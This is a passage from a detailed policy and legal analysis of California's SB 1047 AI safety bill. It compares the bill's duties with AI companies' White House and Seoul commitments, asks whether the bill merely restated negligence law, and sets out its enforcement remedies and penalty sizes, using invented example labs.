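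The Seoul commitments apply to general-purpose models that match or exceed the abilities of the most advanced ones. Their scope therefore changes as the technology advances, whereas SB 1047's thresholds were to stay fixed until 2027.

The signers promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promised to set thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable, explain how they chose those thresholds and monitor how close their models came to them. They would describe how they planned to keep risks below the thresholds and what they would do if a model crossed one.

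Signers also committed, "in the extreme", "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if no safeguards could keep the risk below the threshold. This promise, which the White House text lacks, is the closest either text comes to SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

Each company had to publish a safety framework about severe risks by the next AI summit, in France, and assign roles, responsibilities and resources for carrying it out. It could withhold details whose publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information, but it would share more, as appropriate, with "trusted actors" such as the government of the country where it was headquartered. It would also explain how, "if at all", outsiders took part in checking whether it followed its framework, a promise it could satisfy by explaining that they took no part.

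The signers also affirmed a shorter version of the eight White House commitments. Seven of the signers had never made the original commitments.

Lofgren objected that the standards behind the bill did "not yet exist", and Wiener cited the Seoul commitments as part of his answer. The commitments are weak evidence that such standards existed, because they let each company choose its own thresholds and tests. Wiener's other example, a detailed federal draft on managing the risk of misuse, is better evidence.

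Some labs had also written their own frameworks by mid-2024. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three tied stronger precautions to specified dangerous abilities, much as every signer of the Seoul text later agreed to do. OpenAI's framework also provided for outside audits of its risk evaluations, at intervals OpenAI would choose. Meta and xAI had not yet published comparable frameworks. Each framework committed only the company that wrote it, so the comparison below uses the two joint texts.

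### The bill's duties one by one

The table lists duties from the California Legislature's final text of the bill. "Already promised" means a company that kept both sets of commitments in full would have had little left to do. "Partly promised" means it would have had to do noticeably more, or meet a standard that someone else set. "New" means neither set of commitments contains a definite promise of that kind.

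| Duty in SB 1047 | Nearest promise | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the model for catastrophic risk before release | White House: red-team major releases. Seoul: assess risks before deployment | Already promised |
| Protect the model weights | White House: limited access, insider-threat programme, secure storage | Already promised |
| Put senior staff in charge of compliance | Seoul: assign roles, responsibilities and resources | Already promised |
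| Adopt, publish and follow a safety and security protocol | Seoul: publish a safety framework | Partly promised |
| Take reasonable care to install safeguards | Seoul: keep risks below the company's own thresholds | Partly promised |
| Do not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Seoul: do not deploy if risks cannot stay below those thresholds | Partly promised |
| Keep test records detailed enough for others to replicate the tests | White House: publish reports on evaluations | Partly promised |
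| Make the model's actions traceable to it | White House: mark AI-generated audio and images | Partly promised |
| Be able to carry out a full shutdown | None | New |
| Hire an independent auditor every year and publish the report | Seoul: explain outsiders' role, "if at all" | New |
| Send the Attorney General a signed statement every year | None | New |
| Report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours | White House: "work toward" sharing information | New |
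| Protect whistleblowers and run an internal reporting channel | None | New |
| Check the identity of customers who rent enough computing to train a covered model | None | New |

By this count, the companies had already promised three of the fourteen duties and partly promised five, and the other six were new. Splitting or merging rows would change the totals, and some duties matter more to the bill's purpose than others, as testing does compared with putting senior staff in charge. The table leaves out penalties because any law that codified a promise would attach some consequence to breaking it.

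Some of the marks are debatable. Weight security is marked "already promised," although the White House text does not mention the skilled, well-funded attackers that the bill named. But the companies had promised to protect unreleased weights as they would their most valuable trade secrets, which for a rich technology company should already mean defending against such attackers.

The protocol SB 1047 required comes close to being "already promised", since companies that signed the Seoul commitments had agreed to publish a safety framework. But the bill set the protocol's contents and deadline, and required the company to follow what it had written. The Seoul text let companies' approaches "evolve" as long as they explained the changes publicly. The Seoul deadline for publishing a framework had not arrived when the bill passed, so a signer without one had only promised to write it.

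The ban on unsafe releases is the hardest provision to judge. The Seoul commitments let each company decide what level of risk is intolerable, whereas under SB 1047 a court could have found a risk unreasonable whatever the company thought. For example, a lab might set its threshold at a model that could guide a complete beginner through making a known biological weapon. If its new model can't do that but gives a trained biologist dangerous help that isn't available elsewhere, the lab could release it without breaking its Seoul commitment, but might still have broken the California law. But a lab with strict thresholds would have faced little risk from the ban.

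### What nobody had promised

SB 1047's audit requirement went beyond the White House and Seoul commitments. The bill required an outside auditor to examine the company and report publicly on whether it had obeyed the law. The White House commitments include external red-teaming, and the Seoul text mentions independent evaluators "as appropriate", but red-teamers test a model, not the company's compliance. A lab could hire them for every release and still never let an outsider check whether it followed its own safety plan.

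In his *Fortune* op-ed for the bill, Bengio compared its safety requirements with the White House commitments and called basic testing a minimum that many of the affected companies should be able to meet, Andrews reports. On testing, then, he agreed with Wiener that the bill required little that was unfamiliar. But he also wrote that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework", which only makes sense as an argument for the bill if it gave outsiders a power to check companies' work that they lacked under the voluntary commitments.

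Incident reporting was arguably promised in part, since the companies had agreed to work towards sharing information about dangerous capabilities and attempts to defeat their safeguards. But that promise had no deadline, didn't specify which events to report, and could be carried out through an industry forum. A lab that lost control of its model weights could have kept the promise without telling any California official. The Seoul promise to share details with a company's "home government" would not have required this either, because the text defines that as the government of the country where the company has its headquarters. For an American lab, that is the U.S. government rather than California's.

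The shutdown duty would have changed less in practice, because it covered only copies under the developer's control, and a company that runs a model on its own machines can usually turn it off. But neither text contains a promise to maintain that ability. The Seoul promise not to deploy a dangerous model applies to the decision to release it, and a shutdown may become necessary months later.

There is direct evidence that company insiders thought a promise on whistleblowers was missing. In June 2024, current and former AI company employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", which the Assembly committee quoted at the top of its analysis. The employees wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They called on the companies to commit to principles of openness, which they would be unlikely to do if the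 companies had already made those commitments.

The customer checks were also new because they applied to whoever operated the computing cluster. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out computing power and had signed both sets of commitments, but they signed as developers of AI models. Neither text includes a promise to find out what their customers were training.

### Where the promises went further than the bill

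In a few areas, the companies had promised more than SB 1047 would have required. They had agreed to *external* red-teaming of major releases, whereas the bill would have let developers do all pre-release testing themselves. They had also agreed to publish reports that included their safety evaluations and adversarial test results, except for anything irresponsible to disclose, whereas SB 1047 would have let them keep test results private.

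Signers of the Seoul commitments also promised not to *develop* a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. SB 1047's ban did not apply to training. The 5 June text had required developers of non-exempt models to refrain from training while an unreasonable risk remained, but the committee removed that clause.

These differences make "codifies" a loose description even of the testing rules. A law that codified the promises would have required outside testers and published results. SB 1047 instead let companies test their own models and keep the details private, and required an auditor to check their compliance with the law. In these respects the bill was milder than what the companies had agreed to, though there is a reasonable case for that choice, since detailed results about dangerous abilities may help people who want to misuse them.

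### Whether every likely developer had signed

In his July letter, Wiener described the large labs as "the ones that would be covered by SB 1047" and said they had already publicly committed to the testing. Taken literally, this means every developer covered by the bill had made that commitment.

Wiener's claim was true of the best-known American labs. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not sign the White House commitments, but it signed the Seoul ones six weeks before Wiener's letter, and so had promised both risk assessments and red-teaming by then. The letter mentions only the White House commitments, but the claim was true of xAI because of the Seoul ones.

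Apple joined the White House commitments more than three weeks after the July letter and did not sign the Seoul commitments. If Apple or Nvidia had trained a covered model, its commitments would have required it to red-team the model, but not to set risk thresholds or hold back a model that crossed them.

The claim is weaker for developers abroad. Wiener stressed in the July letter that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based. Zhipu.ai was the only Chinese AI developer that had signed either text. Alibaba and ByteDance, both large enough to train expensive models, had not. Mistral, a French company, had signed only the Seoul text.

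Companies that fine-tuned someone else's covered model above the bill's thresholds would also have counted as developers under the bill. Nobody could have listed these companies in advance or known what they had promised. By August, Wiener was referring to commitments by "the largest AI companies", which fits the evidence much better than his July claim about the labs the bill would cover.

### How far each wording holds

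The claim is accurate if it means only that SB 1047's central duty, to test powerful models for catastrophic risk before releasing them, matched what the leading companies had promised. The White House text contains a detailed promise to test, and the Seoul text adds a promise to act on the results. Wiener's letter to Lofgren fits this weak reading well, except that the bill in print on 11 August still required "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, which was stricter than the "reasonable steps" he described. The amendments a few days later brought the bill closer to his description.

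The July letter is also accurate, though incomplete, apart from its claim about who had signed. Its phrase "these and other important safety requirements" makes clear that the bill went beyond the commitments, which counts against any accusation that Wiener hid the bill's additions. The letter says little about what the other requirements were. It gives the shutdown ability as an example of "other basic safety precautions" but leaves out audits, although the bill's text at the time would have required an auditor's certificate before release from 2028.

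Wiener's May version of the claim is the mildest but also one of the least well supported, because it depends on what companies were actually doing and on a testing standard stricter than any they had promised to meet.

The strong reading of the claim, that the bill as a whole turned existing promises into law, is wrong. The audit, the signed statement, the 72-hour reports, the shutdown duty, the whistleblower rules and the customer checks did not come from either set of commitments. The statement of 28 August encourages this reading because its subject is the bill and it mentions nothing else that the bill did. An ordinary listener would have concluded that the companies had already agreed to the substance of SB 1047. The statement is overstated by the standard used here, though not false, since the bill did codify some commitments and Wiener did not say that was all it did.

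Supporters could reply that the audit, the signed statement and the incident reports are part of codifying the testing promise, because a promise cannot become law without some means of checking that companies keep it. This is partly right, since a legal duty to test would be worth little if no official could find out whether a company had tested. But lawmakers had other ways to check. They could have relied on the Attorney General to investigate complaints and demand documents. Until June the bill had no compulsory outside audit, so its drafters evidently thought then that they could enforce the testing duty without one. The reply also doesn't explain the shutdown duty or the customer checks.

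Wiener had already written a short, accurate description of the bill in July. His later press statement also had to be short, and he may have expected reporters to know the rest of the bill, but "codifies commitments that the largest AI companies have already voluntarily made, and adds other safety requirements" would have been only five words longer. The claim that the bill *only* or *merely* codified the companies' promises is false, but none of the supporters quoted here made it, and it would be unfair to attribute it to Wiener.

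## The claim that the bill added nothing to ordinary negligence law

Supporters also compared SB 1047 with ordinary tort law, which already applied to everyone and lets people sue for compensation when someone wrongfully harms them. Negligence is its broadest branch. The sponsors' *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* ends by saying that developers "already have liability for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm" under tort law, and that the bill "provides more clarity".

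Others also compared the bill's standard to existing law. In his guide to the bill, thezvi called reasonable care "the default standard in common law", the law that judges make case by case. In *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that Ketan Ramakrishnan, a Yale law professor, had told him by phone that on liability the bill mostly clarified what was probably already true. After the veto, the think tank Carnegie Endowment (2024) listed the standard's similarity to existing law among the supporters' arguments.

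Wiener had apparently used a version of the argument in his letter of 1 July to two investment firms. One of them, Andreessen Horowitz (2024), understood him to mean that the bill created no new liability for startups, partly because they were already liable under existing law. It replied on 2 August under the heading "SB 1047 creates new civil liability".

None of these supporters said that the bill added nothing. Brookings came closest, saying that the bill "largely clarifies" reasonable care instead of creating new compliance standards, just before it listed the yearly audit.

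### How negligence works in California

A person who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

- *Duty*: the defendant owed the injured person a duty of care. Section 1714 of California's Civil Code, which dates from 1872, makes everyone responsible for injuries they cause by "want of ordinary care or skill". Courts therefore start by assuming that a duty exists, and make exceptions for reasons of public policy.
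- *Breach*: the defendant was less careful than a reasonable person would have been. A jury usually decides this. It can weigh the danger against the burden of avoiding it, and consider what others in the same business do.
- *Causation*: the carelessness was a substantial factor in bringing about the harm, and the harm was of a foreseeable kind.
- *Damage*: somebody actually suffered harm.

If a courier firm ignores a mechanic's warning about a van's brakes and the van hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue. If the firm instead scraps the van before it causes an accident, nobody can sue, although the firm was just as careless. The duty of care exists before any accident, but courts generally do not enforce it until a breach has hurt someone. The claim then belongs to the injured person, who has to gather the evidence and pay for the case.

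Negligence law also usually does not compensate people who have lost only money, with no injury to themselves or their property. Andreessen Horowitz used this principle, called the *economic loss rule*, to argue that developers' existing liability was limited. It quoted *Sheen v. Wells Fargo*, a 2022 case in which the California Supreme Court refused to let a homeowner sue his bank in negligence for mishandling his request to change his loan terms. The homeowner and the bank had a contract, and the court would not use tort law to add to it. Andreessen Horowitz reasoned that contracts also govern most software use.

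That argument is fair for a business that loses money because a chatbot makes errors in its accounts, but it is much weaker for the disasters SB 1047 was meant to prevent. Most of the dead and injured would have no contract with the developer, and the rule does not block claims for physical injury or property damage.

But the rule can also defeat claims by people who have no contract with the defendant. In 2019 the same court held that businesses near a months-long gas leak outside Los Angeles could not recover lost income from the gas company in negligence. If an AI-assisted attack blacked out a city, a factory with ruined machinery could sue, but a theatre that lost only a week's ticket sales probably could not. So the sponsors were right that everyone owes reasonable care, but that duty does not cover every loss.

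### What was unsettled about AI developers

There was little doubt that the general duty covered AI companies. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, May 2024) said that developers of the most advanced models already had considerable exposure to liability. Dean Ball, a policy writer and critic of SB 1047, agreed. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he wrote that tort liability is always in the background unless a law removes it, and that no law does so for software. An article in Lawfare, a legal publication, said that courts did not have to wait for legislation before allowing negligence claims against AI developers.

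The California Attorney General, who would have enforced SB 1047, later took the same position. The *California AG’s Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* (2025) warned businesses that they could be liable in tort if their use of AI caused harm, particularly if that use was negligent.

It was much less clear how courts would apply the duty. Ramakrishnan and two colleagues wrote RAND's 2024 report *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* to explain to developers, policymakers and other non-lawyers what liability AI development might involve, evidently not expecting them to know already.

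The hardest question was whether a developer is liable when someone else misuses its model. Van der Merwe and colleagues explained that courts now tend to excuse a defendant if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies would struggle to argue that, because many have publicly warned of serious misuse. But some courts have protected gun manufacturers from liability even for foreseeable misuse, partly because they thought such liability would be bad policy. Courts in different states could therefore rule differently on AI.

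Negligence law had not settled whether AI developers are liable when someone else uses their models to cause harm. This matters a great deal for SB 1047, because two of its four kinds of critical harm, weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks on infrastructure, would usually involve a human wrongdoer. The bill required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from "materially enabling" such harm. It clarified the law if California's courts would have imposed the same duty anyway, but created a new duty if they would have treated AI developers like gun manufacturers. In 2024 nobody could be sure which they would have done, so the claim that the bill clarified the law was partly a prediction about future court decisions.

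A negligence claim would also have been difficult to prove. Van der Merwe and colleagues gave the example of a thief who uses a model to steal someone's bank login. The victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which company's model it was. They added that judges sometimes limit liability for enormous harms, and that a company cannot pay out more than it has. The threat of a lawsuit therefore gives a company too little reason to guard against the largest disasters.

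In other respects, existing law might have turned out stricter than the bill. If a court classified a model as a product, the developer could face *products liability*, under which manufacturers sometimes have to pay for a defect even if they were careful. Ramakrishnan's 2026 article *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* found that no state court had clearly decided whether software is a product or a service, and concluded that ordinary negligence was still the only kind of tort liability that clearly applied to AI developers.

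Ramakrishnan also described the first large group of lawsuits over general-purpose models, many of them about chatbots that had allegedly driven users to suicide. In one, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida declined in 2025 to dismiss the case. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court has ruled on it. Section 1714.46 of California's Civil Code, passed in 2025, stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. These developments support the sponsors' claim that developers could already be sued, but they do not establish who is liable when a criminal uses a model to attack a power grid.

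### The argument in three steps

Put as strongly as possible, the supporters' argument runs as follows:

1. AI developers already owe other people reasonable care.
2. SB 1047 requires developers to take reasonable care.
3. Therefore SB 1047 adds no duty.

The first step is sound, apart from the gaps for financial loss and the doubts about misuse. The second was true only after the August amendments. When Wiener and Andreessen Horowitz exchanged letters in July and August, the bill still required the stricter standard of "reasonable assurance".

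Even for the final text, the conclusion does not follow, because SB 1047 required more than reasonable care. Section 22603 of the California Legislature's final text uses the phrase "reasonable care" five times, for the protections in the protocol, the testing procedure, the safeguards before release, the tracing of a model's actions, and other appropriate measures against unreasonable risk. The requirements for the audit, the signed statement and the 72-hour incident report have no such qualifier. A developer that missed the reporting deadline could not have defended itself by showing that it had otherwise been careful.

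California's traffic law combines the two kinds of rule in the same way. It forbids driving faster than is "reasonable or prudent", which largely restates the ordinary duty of care. It also requires drivers to have a licence and insurance. Even an excellent driver breaks the law by driving without insurance, so the insurance rule adds a separate duty rather than clarifying what careful driving means.

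Some of the bill's extra duties were also unlike anything in negligence law. People owe the duty of care to those they might injure, but developers would have owed the signed statement and the incident reports to the state. Only the Attorney General would have had an express right under the bill to sue over a developer's safety duties.

The bill's testing and record-keeping duties would have countered an incentive that negligence law creates. A company that investigates its model's dangers may produce evidence that a victim's lawyers can later use against it, so fear of lawsuits can discourage it from investigating. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures could solve this problem by requiring companies to investigate and document risks, as SB 1047 would have done. Ramakrishnan still considered the problem serious in 2026, because society depends heavily on developers to find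 out what their models can do.

Brookings therefore overstated its case. The word "largely" keeps its sentence from being false, but a yearly outside audit is a new compliance standard on any ordinary reading. The Legislature evidently thought so too, since Section 22608 made the bill's duties "cumulative with any other duties or obligations imposed under other law". The sponsors' walkthrough has a separate entry for that rule.

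The same section meant that obeying the bill would not have protected a developer from private lawsuits. Victims of an AI disaster could also have tried to use a breach of SB 1047 to show that the developer was careless. California's Evidence Code presumes carelessness if a defendant broke a safety law and so caused the kind of injury the law was designed to prevent, to someone it was designed to protect. The bill might therefore have made some private claims easier to win, although it did not give victims a new right to sue.

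### Changes to the liability rules themselves

Supporters could accept all this and still argue that the bill left the rules of *liability* roughly unchanged. Four provisions are relevant to that narrower claim.

Section 22603(c) would have prohibited a developer from releasing a model, or using it for most purposes, if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable a critical harm. The sponsors called this an extremely common legal standard. The phrase is common, but in negligence law it applies to claims for damage that has already happened, whereas the bill would have made the release itself unlawful.

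The ban also did not mention care. Suppose a developer tests its model thoroughly, finds nothing wrong and releases it, and the model turns out to have had a dangerous ability that no test at the time could have detected. The developer took reasonable care, but whether it broke section 22603(c) depends on whether "unreasonable risk" means a risk that the developer should have known about or one that existed whether or not the developer should have known. A court would probably have chosen the first meaning, because negligence law judges risks by what the defendant could have foreseen. On that reading, the ban required no more caution than negligence law did, but it applied earlier.

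**The factors for judging care.** Section 22606(b) listed four considerations for a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its safety and security protocol
- how faithfully it had followed the protocol
- whether the protocol was worse than, similar to or better than those of developers with comparably powerful models
- how rigorously it had investigated, documented and managed the risks of critical harm

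All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". The sponsors' word "clarity" fits best here. Courts already compare defendants with others in their industry, and van der Merwe and colleagues wrote that courts generally treat a failure to follow safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. The comparison with other developers would have applied this practice to AI. The factors that depend on the protocol go further, since negligence law does not require a company to have one.

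The list would still have left open how to weigh the factors and what makes a protocol good. Because one factor was a comparison with other developers, a strong new safeguard at one lab would have made its rivals' protocols look worse, while a weak protocol would have counted as comparable if every lab had a weak one. The list also formally applied only to reasonable care "as required in Section 22603", so a judge in a private negligence case could have consulted it but would not have had to.

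Van der Merwe and colleagues noted that contracts can sometimes limit the general duty of care. Section 22606(c) would have voided any contract term that waived a developer's liability for violating the bill, or that shifted that liability to someone else in exchange for access to the developer's products. For example, a lab might let a small software company build on its model only if the company agreed to pay any damages the lab later owed. Under SB 1047, the lab could not have enforced that promise where its liability came from violating the bill.

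The bill's limits on contracts that waive or shift liability were partly existing law. Section 1668 of the Civil Code already voids contracts that exempt people from responsibility for their own violations of law. The bill's main addition was the ban on shifting liability to customers. That ban would not have stopped a lab from buying insurance, because an insurer does not take on the risk in exchange for use of the model.

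A company is normally not liable for the debts of a company it owns. A lab could therefore put its riskiest model in a subsidiary with few assets, so that victims who won in court could collect little. California courts can already ignore the separation between companies when respecting it would produce an unjust result, but they treat this as an exceptional remedy.

SB 1047 would have said that courts "shall" disregard the legal separation between affiliated companies and hold them jointly liable if the companies had arranged their structure "to purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that structure obstructed the collection of penalties or damages, or the enforcement of an injunction. An ordinary subsidiary set up for tax or management reasons would not have met the first condition. The rule strengthened an existing remedy more than it created a new one, but the change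 was large enough for a lab's lawyers to notice.

### Two labs compared

The bill differs from ordinary negligence law when nothing goes wrong. Suppose nobody is hurt, and Larkspur, the invented lab with the $150 million model, tests its model well, follows its protocol and reports everything it should, but never hires an auditor.

Larkspur is not liable under negligence law because there is no damage, and negligence law never required an audit. It has, however, broken section 22603(e) of the bill. The Attorney General could ask a court to order the audit, but could not collect a civil penalty, because the violation caused no harm and no imminent danger. The bill therefore gave Larkspur a legal duty that it did not have before.

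An engineer at Marlstone, a second invented lab, warns that its new model can give precise instructions for attacking power grid control systems. Managers release it without further safeguards. Criminals then use the model to black out a region for nine days, an attack they could not have carried out without it. Sixty people die, the electricity company loses $600 million of equipment, and local businesses lose $400 million in trade.

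| Who might recover | Negligence law alone | With SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Families of the dead | Compensation, if the court accepts a duty to guard against criminal misuse and the jury finds carelessness | The same, with the protocol and test records as possible evidence |
| The electricity company | The cost of its equipment, on the same conditions | The same |
| Businesses that lost only trade | Probably nothing | Probably nothing in their own lawsuits |
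| The state | Compensation for damage to its own property | That, plus a civil penalty and other remedies in a suit by the Attorney General |

The families' claims look much the same in both columns, which is the best evidence for the supporters' view. Marlstone was careless by any standard, and its engineer's warning would be powerful evidence with or without the bill. If Marlstone had taken every reasonable precaution, it would probably not have been liable to the families for negligence in either case.

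In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) welcomed the spring version of the bill but objected that it held developers liable only if they failed to take the precautions it listed. He preferred *strict liability*, under which a developer pays for the harm its model causes however careful it was. SB 1047 never adopted that rule, so supporters were right to deny that developers would have had to pay for every disaster.

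The bill differed most clearly from ordinary negligence law in what it allowed the state to do. The Attorney General could have sued Marlstone without waiting for the families, relying on a statute that required safeguards against misuse. The families would still have had to persuade a court that Marlstone owed them a duty despite the criminals' part in the attack.

thezvi made a similar comparison. He wrote that after a disaster the main differences would be that courts could consider the protocol and the risk assessment, and that the Attorney General would have clear standing to sue. That is a good summary, although he was too confident that a careless developer would probably "lose big" under existing law. On misuse, the law was less settled than that. He also stated plainly that the bill's main addition to existing law was transparency. He even accepted that one could reasonably see the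 audit as a real additional cost. His claim about reasonable care was therefore accurate, because he applied it to the standard of care and explained what else the bill required.

### How much the bill clarified

The sponsors also worded their claim more carefully than Brookings did. They wrote, correctly, that developers were already *liable* for carelessness, and did not claim that developers already had every duty in the bill. Earlier entries in their walkthrough listed the audit, the signed statement and the incident reports. Only someone who read the final bullet point alone might have concluded that SB 1047 merely restated tort law.

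The August amendments made the supporters' claim much easier to defend. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care," a more established standard that Brookings noted has centuries of court decisions behind it. A judge could have drawn on those decisions to interpret the bill's central duty. The sponsors also explained parts of the definition of critical harm in tort terms. They expected judges to ask whether the harm would have happened without the developer's actions, a standard test of causation.

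There is also a good argument for stating an existing duty in a statute. In the conversation Marcus reported, Ramakrishnan said that tort law cannot deter people who "don't know the law exists and applies to them". An AI executive who had never thought about negligence would probably have noticed a California statute written for companies like theirs. Van der Merwe and colleagues also thought legislation could reduce uncertainty, especially by specifying which precautions reasonable care requires.

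SB 1047 only partly clarified what reasonable care required. It made clear that reasonable care included testing for catastrophic abilities and guarding against misuse, but state guidance, industry practice and eventually the courts would have had to settle how much testing was enough and which safeguards would do. The bill also could not remove the uncertainty in private lawsuits, because it left the existing law on them in place. The phrase "more clarity than existing tort law" is accurate, since existing law offered AI developers so little, but a company still could not have been sure that its own safety plan was good enough.

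## The claim that developers could be sued only after a catastrophe

Under negligence law, people can usually sue only after someone has been injured. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, a letter to the two investment firms dated 1 July 2024, Wiener called the liability created by SB 1047 "profoundly smaller and more narrow than existing law". He wrote that only the Attorney General could sue, and "if and only if" the developer of a covered model had failed to evaluate its safety or take steps against catastrophic risk, "and if a catastrophe then occurs".

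Wiener was responding to a real fear, stressed by both firms, that the bill could make developers liable. He replied that anyone harmed by an AI model, large or small, could already sue its developer. But "if and only if" allows no exceptions, and it is fair to hold his sentence to the standard he set for both firms elsewhere in the letter, where he asked them to stick to "what the bill actually does — not fiction or exaggeration".

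### The rules in print on 1 July

Going by LegiScan's dates, the version of the bill in print on 1 July was the 20 June version. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had described the enforcement rules in its 18 June analysis, which also set out the amendments printed on 20 June. The committee announced no change to those rules, and noted only that Wiener had promised to restructure them later with the Assembly Judiciary Committee. Its description should therefore hold for the 20 June version.

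According to the committee, the Attorney General could sue on "reasonable cause to believe that a person is in violation" of the bill. The state could then ask for two kinds of remedy:

- *Court orders and damages.* A court could order the developer to stop doing something, shut the model down or delete it along with its weights. It could also award money to the people affected. It could do these things only "in response to harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety".
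- *Civil penalties*, which are fines that a court imposes without a criminal conviction. The maximum was 10% of the cost of developing the model, leaving out labour, for a first violation and 30% for any later one. The committee mentioned these after the limit on the other remedies and gave no such limit for them.

Wiener's sentence does not fit these rules. An imminent risk was enough for a court order, so nobody had to wait for a catastrophe or even an accident. The committee gave no minimum size for harm that had occurred, and a developer could apparently have faced a penalty for a violation that hurt nobody. *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the California Legislature's official digest of an April draft, likewise said that the bill would "punish a violation of these provisions with a civil penalty", without mentioning harm.

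He also understated the range of conduct that could lead to a lawsuit. The Attorney General could sue over a violation of any of the bill's provisions, which in June included a requirement that developers selling access to a covered model publish a uniform price schedule. A developer that tested its model perfectly could still have been sued for keeping its prices secret, and a cloud company that trained no models could have been sued for failing to check a customer's identity.

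The Judiciary Committee passed the bill on 2 July, and the version printed the next day had a reworked enforcement section. *California Dreamin'* (2024), by the law firm Foley & Lardner, lists the remedies in that version: injunctions, declarations, orders to modify, shut down or delete a model, damages, legal fees and anything else the court thought appropriate. It doesn't mention harm as a condition for any of them. This is weak evidence that the July text had no such condition, since a short summary could easily leave it out, but nothing in the summary suggests that the state had to wait for a catastrophe before suing.

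In Wiener's defence, the whole bill was about catastrophes, and a state lawyer with limited time would seldom sue a lab when nothing had gone wrong. He may also have been thinking of the new enforcement scheme he was then negotiating. His claim was false as a statement of what the bill allowed, but it would have been a reasonable prediction if he had written that the state would *probably* sue only after a disaster.

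### What the state could ask for under the final text

The August amendments brought the bill closer to Wiener's description but did not make the two match. Section 22606 of the final text lets the Attorney General "bring a civil action for a violation of this chapter" and lists what the state can recover.

| Remedy | Harm the text requires | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty on a developer for a safety violation | Death, bodily harm, harm to property, theft, or an imminent risk or threat to public safety | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% |
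| Civil penalty for mistreating whistleblowers | None stated | Set by the Labor Code |
| Civil penalty on a cluster operator or auditor | None stated | $50,000, then $100,000; $10 million in total for related violations |
| Injunctive or declaratory relief | None stated | None stated |
| Damages | None stated, but there must be a loss to compensate | None stated |
| Punitive damages | None stated, but the Civil Code requires malice, oppression or fraud | None stated |
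| Legal fees and costs | None stated | None stated |

The list ends with "any other relief that the court deems appropriate".

The harm needed for the main penalty is far below critical harm, which starts at mass casualties or $500 million of damage. An injury to one person would be enough, and the clause sets no minimum for harm to property. Suppose criminals used the model from Marlstone, the invented lab that released it despite an engineer's warning that it could help people attack power grids, and they only burned out one $40,000 transformer. The damage would be far below critical harm, but the state could still seek a penalty because Marlstone failed to take reasonable care over its safeguards and that failure led to harm to property.

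The word "theft" may have lowered the threshold for a lawsuit further. Thieves who copy a lab's model weights take its property, so the clause, read literally, would have let the state fine the lab for the security lapse that let them in, even if they never used the model. A court might have found that odd, since the lab is the victim, but the clause does not specify whose property must be stolen.

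A penalty could also come before any harm if the violation amounted to an "imminent risk or threat to public safety". The bill did not define "imminent". If a lab published the weights of a model that could plan attacks on power grids, the state might have argued that the risk was imminent from that day. The lab would have answered that nobody was yet planning an attack.

The main penalty would have applied only to violations on or after 1 January 2026, a year after the training rules would have taken effect. A lab that trained a covered model in 2025 without a safety plan could have faced a court order, but not this penalty, for what it did that year.

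*Injunctive relief* is a court order to do something or stop doing it. *Declaratory relief* is a ruling on the parties' legal rights, without an order or an award of money. The bill's final text stated no harm requirement for either, so the state could have gone to court over a weak safety plan, a missing audit or a late incident report before anyone was harmed. Before granting an injunction, judges normally weigh what it would prevent against the burden on the defendant, so the Attorney General would have had an easier time getting an order to hire an auditor than an order to take a popular model off the market.

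One supporter of the bill, the Future of Life Institute, correctly described the point that Wiener got wrong in July. The institute is a nonprofit that called in 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Its *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024), based on the text of 19 August, told journalists that developers would face no civil penalties without "actual harm or an imminent risk or threat to public safety". It added that a court could still order a developer to fix an "egregious vulnerability" before a critical harm occurred, or to reduce an unreasonable risk before distributing the model further. The advisory was slightly wrong about penalties, because a developer that punished a whistleblower could have faced one even if the public was in no danger.

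Damages normally compensate someone for a loss. In June the committee had described them as damages "to persons aggrieved", but the final text says only "monetary damages" and does not specify who would have received the money. The bill tied punitive damages, an extra sum meant to punish, to the Civil Code's ordinary rule. In American courts each side usually pays its own lawyers even if it wins, but under SB 1047 a developer that lost could have had to pay the state's lawyers as well as its own.

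The civil penalties themselves would have gone into a state fund for enforcing public rights, and not to the victims.

### How large the penalties could be

The main penalty depended on the cost of the computing power used to train the model, based on average cloud prices at the time. A model that cost $100 million is at the bill's threshold, so its penalty figures are close to the lowest possible for a newly trained covered model.

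| Cost of training compute | First violation, at most | Each later violation, at most |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $10 million | $30 million |
| $1 billion | $100 million | $300 million |

These are maximums, and a court could have imposed much less. The percentages also applied to a narrower base than in June, when they covered the whole cost of developing the model apart from labour, including training data and failed experiments, which can be expensive. If a lab spent $150 million on the final training run and another $100 million on data and trial runs, its maximum first penalty would have been $25 million under the June rule and $15 million under the final one.

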